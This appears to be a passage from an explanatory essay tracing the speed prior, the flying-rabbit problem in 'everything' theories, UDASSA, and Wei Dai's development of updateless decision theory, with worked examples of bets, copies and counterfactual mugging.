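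Schmidhuber's 2002 paper includes a guarantee about prediction. If the data come from a computation that obeys the postulate, then predictions based on the speed prior do nearly as well as the best possible ones, even if the computation is inefficient or runs on a different machine. For other kinds of data nobody had such a guarantee until Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proved some. They also defined a variant:

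S_Kt(x) = the sum of 2^-l(p) / t(p, x), over every program p that prints x.

It removes the double penalty for program length. It gives every program that prints x in phase i the same weight, 2^-i, and omits the second factor, 2^-l(p). In Dai's comparison, the programs that begin with X now have a total weight of 2^-1000 divided by their running time, and Y with its generator has 2^-1050 divided by its own. X therefore keeps the greater weight unless it is about 2^50 times slower, and there is no obvious reason why reading a bit should take longer than computing one.

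The variant can still be called a speed prior. Filan and colleagues prove that the outputs no program can compute within t steps have a combined probability of at most 1/t, which is Schmidhuber's postulate in its later form. They also prove that programs much slower than a known fast one contribute a vanishing share of the probability as the string grows, as Schmidhuber had shown for his own prior. So the postulate does not require a factor of 4 per bit, and Dai was right that one can favour fast programs without it.

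The two priors do equally well on deterministic sequences. Suppose some program prints the first n bits of a sequence in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Someone who uses either prior to always bet on the likelier next bit makes a number of errors that grows only like log n.

The theorem for random sequences covers only the variant. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time. A predictor who knows this always says heads and errs on about 10% of tosses. A predictor who uses the variant and knows nothing about the coin makes, on average, at most on the order of √(n log n) more errors over n tosses, a negligible share of the tosses as n grows. The same holds for any source of random bits whose probabilities a program can estimate, up to a constant factor, in polynomial time.

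The proof fails for Schmidhuber's prior because of the double penalty. The proof for the variant uses the probability that the true source gives to the data, but for his prior that probability is squared. The resulting limit on extra errors can grow in proportion to n, so it is not a meaningful limit, since n guesses can't produce more than n errors. Filan and colleagues suspect that the theorem is false for Schmidhuber's prior, but they left the question open.

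The double penalty does make the prior much easier to compute. To be sure that the remaining phases of FAST would add less than 0.001 to the total, 10 phases are enough for Schmidhuber's prior, because the rest can add at most 2^-10. For the variant, Filan and colleagues prove only that the phases after the first k add at most 2/(k + 1), because long programs count for more. Getting that bound below 0.001 takes about 2,000 phases, and the last of them alone would take about 2,000 × 2^2000 steps. In general, their method approximates Schmidhuber's prior in time exponential in the length of the string, and the variant in doubly exponential time, where the exponent itself grows exponentially.

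Neither prior can be approximated in polynomial time. If either could be, a simple program could compute the prior's prediction for each next bit and print the opposite. That program would run in polynomial time too, so by the theorem on deterministic sequences the prior should soon predict its output almost perfectly. This is a contradiction, because the program always prints the opposite of the prediction.

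### Predictions about physics

Schmidhuber wanted the speed prior to yield testable predictions about our universe. In his 2000 paper, he predicted that apparent randomness has a hidden pattern and that the universe's future is limited. By 2002 he had added that large-scale quantum computing would not work well.

Schmidhuber's example of a hidden pattern is beta decay, in which a neutron turns into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino at a moment that physicists regard as random. He predicts that a short, fast generator determines these moments, possibly for widely separated neutrons at once. He expects the same of measurements on entangled particles, which are correlated even at a great distance. He suggests that there may be no evidence for such patterns because nobody has looked systematically, and that the generator "may be not all that hard to find".

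That last hope doesn't follow from the speed prior, because a generator can be fast to run and still very hard to discover. Cryptographers design generators to have both properties, and trying every 300-bit starting value for one of them would take up to 2^300 attempts. A failed search would therefore be weak evidence against Schmidhuber, although finding a generator would be very strong evidence for him. Dai's objection also weakens this prediction more than the others. Under the variant prior, it no longer follows from the probabilities and depends instead on the assumption that the universe has a finite program.

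The prediction of a limited future follows almost directly from the postulate. According to the paper, the universe has at most one chance in 2^n of reaching 2^n times its present age, so an infinite future has probability zero. To turn computing time into years, Schmidhuber has to guess that each moment of our universe takes about as long to compute as any other. If later moments take longer, the expected future is shorter. Penalizing each bit only once would change none of this, because the program for our universe keeps the same length as it runs. Anyone who doubts the prediction has to reject the 1/t rule itself, for which Schmidhuber offers little support.

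The prediction about quantum computers also depends on computing time. The basic unit of such a machine is the qubit, or quantum bit. An ordinary computer that simulates n qubits in the straightforward way must keep track of up to 2^n numbers, so each added qubit can double the work. If no ordinary program can do much better, a universe in which a machine with hundreds of good qubits works as designed takes an enormous amount of time to compute, and is therefore very improbable under either speed prior. In the lecture published by Serious Science, Schmidhuber limits the claim to universal quantum computers that could break cryptographic codes, and allows that machines which simulate quantum systems may work nicely.

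This exemption needs a justification, because a grain of salt is also a quantum system, with vastly more interacting particles than any quantum computer has qubits. A universe that simulated salt in full would therefore already be improbable. Schmidhuber could answer that the universe's program may approximate the salt without anyone noticing. Errors in a code-breaking machine would be noticed, because its answers are easy to check by multiplying the factors it found and comparing the result with the original number.

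Experiments so far give some evidence against Schmidhuber but don't refute him. In December 2024, researchers at Google reported in *Nature* that an encoded qubit made fewer errors when they spread it over more physical qubits, an effect that large quantum computers depend on. But as of late 2026, no quantum computer is publicly known to have broken encryption in everyday use, so the kind of machine Schmidhuber ruled out has yet to be built.

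## From locating an observer to choosing an action

On 24 October 1999, Finney pointed out a problem with a prior on programs. The universal dovetailer is one of the shortest programs, so it should be among the most probable, and its output includes every flying rabbit. If we live in what that program computes, Finney argued, nobody has explained why we don't see any. (The archived message lacks a sender, but its author treats Schmidhuber's question to Finney as addressed to him.) Christopher Maloney had seen no problem, since he thought the point of the dovetailer was to create everything from almost no information. Finney replied that explaining the rabbits' absence requires lawless universes to need longer programs than lawful ones, whereas the dovetailer generates both with the same short program.

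### Two ways to keep the rabbit expensive

One repair is not to count a program for many universes as a program for any one of them. Finney thought this would burden the theory with an objective test of what "one universe" is, perhaps a single connected spacetime. Schmidhuber replied the next morning that Kolmogorov complexity already supplies the test, since it counts only programs that compute one universe "and nothing else". He compared the dovetailer to a short program that prints the binary digits of pi. He assumed, though nobody had proved it, that every finite string occurs somewhere in those digits, so they contain the beginning of every universe. But singling out a particular universe there requires an interpreter, and the interpreter's bits count too.

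Finney preferred a repair he credited to Wei Dai. It adds the length of the program that creates a universe to the length of a second program that finds the observer in the output. A pair of programs with lengths l and k then contributes 2^-(l+k) to the observer's probability.

For example, suppose the dovetailer is 300 bits long, a program for our universe alone is 1,000 bits long, and finding our universe in the dovetailer's output takes a 1,000-bit address. The address is that long because it has to identify one of the programs that the dovetailer runs, and in general there is no shorter way to do this than to spell the program out. Finding the observer within our universe takes the same number of bits either way, so the table leaves them out.

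| | Program length only | Schmidhuber's rule | Dai's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dovetailer | 2^-300 | not counted | 2^-1300 |
| Our universe alone | 2^-1000 | 2^-1000 | 2^-1000 |

The dovetailer gets 2^700 times the weight of our universe without a repair, but only 2^-300 times that weight under Dai's rule. A rabbit universe with a 1,050-bit program also needs an address of about 1,050 bits in the dovetailer's output, so it remains 2^50 times less probable than ours whether its own program or the dovetailer generates it.

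Schmidhuber's rule gives one weight to a whole universe, while Dai's gives less weight to observers who are harder to find within it. If a 1,000-bit program creates a vast universe where finding you takes another 400 bits, and a 1,100-bit program creates a small one where it takes 100, then under Dai's rule the longer program contributes 2^200 times as much to your weight.

### Marchal's traveller

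Marchal denied that an observer is in any one computation. Three days before Finney's message, he had reposted an early version of his argument about the copied traveller, which Schmidhuber had already answered in March. Much of the argument depends on the claim that delays don't affect the traveller's probabilities. If they were half and half, they should stay that way even if the machine rebuilds the traveller later in one of the two places than in the other. They also stay the same if one of the places is a perfect virtual environment, so the copies that a dovetailer computes count too. Marchal concluded that what a person should expect depends on the dovetailer's whole infinite run, and that "to be in a universe" has no clear meaning.

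Schmidhuber saw no need to sum over infinitely many "sufficiently similar" computations, since it could all happen in one computable world. Defining "sufficiently similar" precisely would also require extra bits. Most of a universe's probability comes from its shortest program, so one can ignore most of the other ways of computing it. He admitted that he could not follow the thought experiments.

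This answer covers many programs that compute the same universe, but Marchal's traveller appears in many different universes. Dai's rule can handle that because it adds up every way of producing the observer. It does so by letting delays affect a copy's weight, contrary to Marchal's claim that they make no difference. A copy that appears a billion steps later may need about 30 more bits of address, which would cut its weight to about a billionth, even though the copy notices no delay. Anyone who finds Marchal's claim obvious has a reason to reject Dai's rule. But infinitely many copies cannot all have the same positive probability, so Marchal needs a measure on infinite histories. He conceded that getting rid of the flying rabbit completely was "not so easy".

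### UDASSA

Dai had arrived at his rule by asking about consciousness. On 14 January, Dai (1999) wrote in *consciousness based on information or computation?* that two computers independently running the same AI program should contribute twice as much conscious experience as one. He then asked what would follow if the second computer merely copied the first one's state after every operation. The next day, in a passage that Mallah (1999) quotes in *The implementation problem*, he leaned towards basing consciousness on information, because nobody had a formal definition of when a physical system carries out a computation. The *Timeline of decision theory* dates his first description of the create-and-locate rule to 21 January.

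On 30 January Finney applied the rule to a vat of water. Some subset of the billions of molecular collisions in the vat matches the firing of your neurons. Picking out that subset would probably take a program as big as a full simulation of the neurons, so the vat contributes almost nothing to your mind. The rule replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a system is conscious with the question of how much it contributes to a given mind. Finney found it odd that a mind should count for less because noise surrounds it, even though the noise makes no difference from the inside.

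The idea got its name on 10 July 2005, when Finney (2005) combined the universal distribution, another name for the universal prior, with the "absolute self selection assumption" in *UD + ASSA*. An observer-moment is a stretch of experience too short for any perceptible change, and under the assumption you should think of your present one as a random draw from all observer-moments. The combination, UDASSA, makes the probability of drawing each observer-moment proportional to its universal prior. In *Summary of UDASSA*, Finney credits ideas from Dai, Schmidhuber and Tegmark. He notes that the rule seems to allow that you might have been a table or the number 3, and restricts it to things about as complex as we are. Paul Christiano later came up with the same theory. A note in *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* (2011), quoted in the wiki article *UDASSA*, acknowledges that Dai had it first.

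One strange consequence, according to the wiki article, is that if locating you takes ten more bits than locating your neighbour, your neighbour's experience has 1,024 times the measure of yours, though neither of you feels less real than the other.

Five days after naming the theory, Finney (2005) worried in *Problems with the Universal Distribution* that it conflicts with many-worlds physics, an objection he again credited to Dai. If the universe splits at every quantum event, an observer's address has to specify the branch. A thousand fifty-fifty splits could add 1,000 bits to the address and divide the observer's weight by 2^1000. Finney's preferred solution was that most of our measure comes from universes that don't split, where a short pseudorandom generator picks the outcomes. In that case, a theory of all universes would be evidence against many worlds.

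The worry seems overstated. A split that leaves no trace on the observer does not reduce the observer's total weight, because both branches contain the observer and their weights add up. Splits that do shape observers produce different observers in different branches. Each one is very improbable, as any particular lottery winner is, but the total weight of all of them stays the same. Dai had used this same sum against the speed prior.

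Marcus Hutter later treated observers formally in *A Complete Theory of Everything (Will Be Subjective)* (2010). He defines a complete theory as one program for the universe and another that extracts the observer's experience from it, and says we should prefer the theory with the smallest total length. This is close to Dai's 1999 rule.

### Choosing for every copy at once

By 2001 Dai was wondering whether one needs to know where one is at all. Anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that one exists as an observer, requires a reference class, the set of observers from which one counts as a random sample. Nobody had a convincing way of choosing it. On 15 February Dai (2001), in *no need for anthropic reasoning*, imagined an oracle, here a machine that answers people's questions in order to achieve some goal such as social welfare. It isn't sentient, so most proposals would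 leave it out of the reference class, but it can still choose its answers:

1. It simulates all possible worlds and finds every instance of itself, with significant measure, that is about to answer the same question.
2. For each possible answer, it works out roughly what would happen across all the worlds if every instance gave that answer.
3. It gives the answer with the best consequences.

Dai argued that people can do the same. Suppose someone offers you a bet on a coin that has already landed. You win $3 on heads and lose $1 on tails (the amounts are not Dai's). Instances of you exist in heads worlds and in tails worlds, and none can tell which kind it is in. You choose by asking whether you prefer that they all accept, gaining $3 in heads worlds and losing $1 in tails worlds, or that they all refuse, and you do this without asking how probable heads is.

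Schmidhuber answered the next day that this reminded him of "excellent recent work" by Hutter, whose theory of AI later became known as AIXI. Hutter's agent repeatedly acts and then receives an observation and a reward. It considers every program that might be producing those observations and rewards, discards the ones that contradict its record, and weights each remaining program by 2^-length. It then takes the action with the highest expected future reward, assuming it will also choose its later actions as well as it can.

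AIXI and Dai's oracle both go through computable worlds and compare consequences, but they differ in what counts as the agent and what goals it can have. AIXI is outside its candidate worlds, which take its actions as input. It is also uncomputable, so no program on its list contains an exact copy of it. Dai's oracle looks for itself inside the worlds, may find many instances, and chooses for all of them. AIXI seeks reward that arrives through its own input, while the oracle may value things that no instance of it will observe.

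Jacques Mallah, a physicist on the list, objected that Dai's coin example still needs probabilities under another name. If the tails worlds have ten times the measure of the heads worlds, accepting the bet is a mistake. The measure of one outcome divided by the total is an "effective probability", and Dai himself relied on measure when he had the oracle look for instances with "significant measure". Mallah also thought that any sane goal would mainly concern conscious thoughts, so one would still have to identify and measure those. He added that an oracle with good enough simulations would create conscious beings to help someone decide whether to buy one can of vegetables or two.

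Dai replied that one can care about any property of the entire structure of computation. One could even program the oracle to ignore conscious thoughts inside its own simulations, and nobody could objectively refute that value judgement. This is a reasonable answer about goals, but it doesn't explain where the weights in the coin example come from.

Dai answered that in December with an example in *relevance of the real measure* (Dai 2001). Universe A has measure 0.9 and universe B has 0.1. A bet wins $10 in A and loses $10 in B, for an average gain of $8. Someone who cares only about B will refuse the bet and do well in B. Dai proposed that all universes exist but that there is no objective measure. In his proposal, measure is part of an agent's utility function, the numbers that express how much it values each outcome. The speed prior then becomes a kind of preference, and anyone who adopts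 it should act as if large-scale quantum computing were impossible.

Finney objected that you can't choose which reality affects you, and that you are likely to experience A whatever you care about. Dai's proposal works for choosing actions, because doubling a universe's weight and halving the value of everything in it leaves every decision the same. An agent's behaviour therefore can't show whether its weights or its values have changed. But people on the list had wanted to use measure to explain why we don't see flying rabbits. If measure is only a matter of what one cares about, someone who bets on seeing a flying rabbit tomorrow has unusual tastes but hasn't made an error. Dai accepted something like this, since he thought a prediction has no clear meaning without a decision theory.

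In June 2002 Dai tried to show that thinking of oneself as one random copy can lead to the wrong choice. In the later version of his example (Dai 2002, *self-sampling assumption is incorrect*), four copies guess a digit of pi and win prizes for the original. One strategy wins two televisions, and the other wins a television and a stereo. If a television is worth more than a stereo, a copy that averages over who it might be picks the two televisions. A copy that considers itself to be all four "simultaneously" can prefer one of each. Dai soon withdrew the claim that self-sampling was incorrect and said he had probably misused it, but the example still shows that prizes can't always be valued one copy at a time.

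### Towards updateless decision theory

If the multiverse contains everything that is logically consistent, an agent that knew all of logic would already know its own choice and would have nothing left to decide. In April 2002, Dai (2002), in *decision theory papers*, had recommended a paper by the economist Barton Lipman about agents that don't know everything that follows from what they know. Dai built on it in "a framework for multiverse decision theory", which the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* dates to 11 August. The agent considers complete descriptions of the multiverse, some of which may turn out to be contradictory, and multiplies three probabilities:

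expected utility of a choice = the sum of P(description) × P(being at this observer-moment) × P(these consequences) × utility.

The framework added uncertainty about mathematics. It also allowed observer-moments to have different preferences, so Dai borrowed the idea of equilibrium from game theory. A strategy is an equilibrium if no single observer-moment would gain by departing from it while all the others follow it.

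This was a step away from the 2001 proposal. Suppose two copies of an agent care only about their own money, and each must separately choose between keeping $1 and giving the other $3. Each gets $3 if both give but only $1 if both keep, so an agent that chooses for all its instances gives. But both giving is not an equilibrium, because a copy that keeps while the other gives gets $4. Both keeping is an equilibrium, because a copy that gives while the other keeps gets nothing.

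In *proper behavior for a mathematical substructure* (29 March), Dai (2006) dropped both the equilibrium test and the probability of being at a given observer-moment. In his proposal, an ideal agent identifies which mathematical structure it is, finds all the larger structures that contain it, decides which of them it cares about, deduces what each option would lead to in them, and picks the option whose consequences it prefers overall. Dai's new claim was that a difference between physical and mathematical existence would not affect this ideal. Brent Meeker thought this made the agent both a structure and something outside it that chooses. Dai answered that he was a structure that makes decisions, and that he could not deduce those decisions in advance, because if a method for doing so existed, one could build an AI that applied it to itself and did the opposite. Marchal said it was impossible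 for an agent to identify its own structure from the first-person point of view.

By September 2007 Dai had moved away from UDASSA, and he used a bet to explain why in *against UD+ASSA, part 1* (Dai 2007). A mad scientist has uploaded you into a computer and throws a ten-sided die. If it lands on 0, he makes 90 more copies of you. Every copy must guess whether the die landed on 0, and a correct guess wins money for your family. The ten equally likely outcomes contain 100 copies in total, and 91 of them are in the world where the die shows 0, so UDASSA puts the probability of a 0 at 91%. But guessing "no" wins the money in nine of the ten outcomes, and your family doesn't benefit from the extra copies. In *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, Dai (2007) criticized the universal prior, warning that an AI programmed with UDASSA could never believe in uncomputable phenomena, whatever it observed. He still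 thought the theory could serve as "a kind of stepping stone".

Dai published the theory he arrived at as *Towards a New Decision Theory* on the rationality forum LessWrong on 13 August 2009. It treats the agent as a program S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must choose an output. The agent looks for every place where the programs it cares about run S on X, or run anything logically tied to S, and chooses the output that makes those programs run as it prefers. In 2001 Dai had asked what would happen if all instances chose alike. In the 2009 theory they have to, because a program has only one output for a given input, so if the two copies with the dollars have the same input, both give.

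The new theory also keeps worlds that contradict what the agent has seen. In counterfactual mugging, a problem that Vladimir Nesov had published that March, a reliable predictor called Omega tosses a coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. In Dai's version the agent starts with $100. If it would pay, it ends up with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. If it would refuse, it has $100 either way. An agent that sees heads and rules out the tails world, as AIXI would, keeps its $100. Dai's agent still counts the tails world, so it pays, and people came to call the theory updateless for this reason. The theory keeps the benefits of Bayesian prediction where they matter. For example, when the task is to predict the colours of balls drawn from an urn, the agent's best strategy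 gives the same probabilities as updating. Dai left two large problems open: how to reason under uncertainty about mathematics and how to translate human preferences into preferences about programs.

Schmidhuber's documented influence is on UDASSA, for which Finney credited him. Dai wrote in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"* that he came up with UDASSA and moved away from it before updateless decision theory. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, he later called the 2006 message "a 2006 proto-UDT". The 2001 proposal closely resembles the 2009 theory, but the 2009 post mentions only ideas from the forum and "a few of my own". The only link to AIXI is a resemblance, which Schmidhuber pointed out after Dai had posted his proposal.
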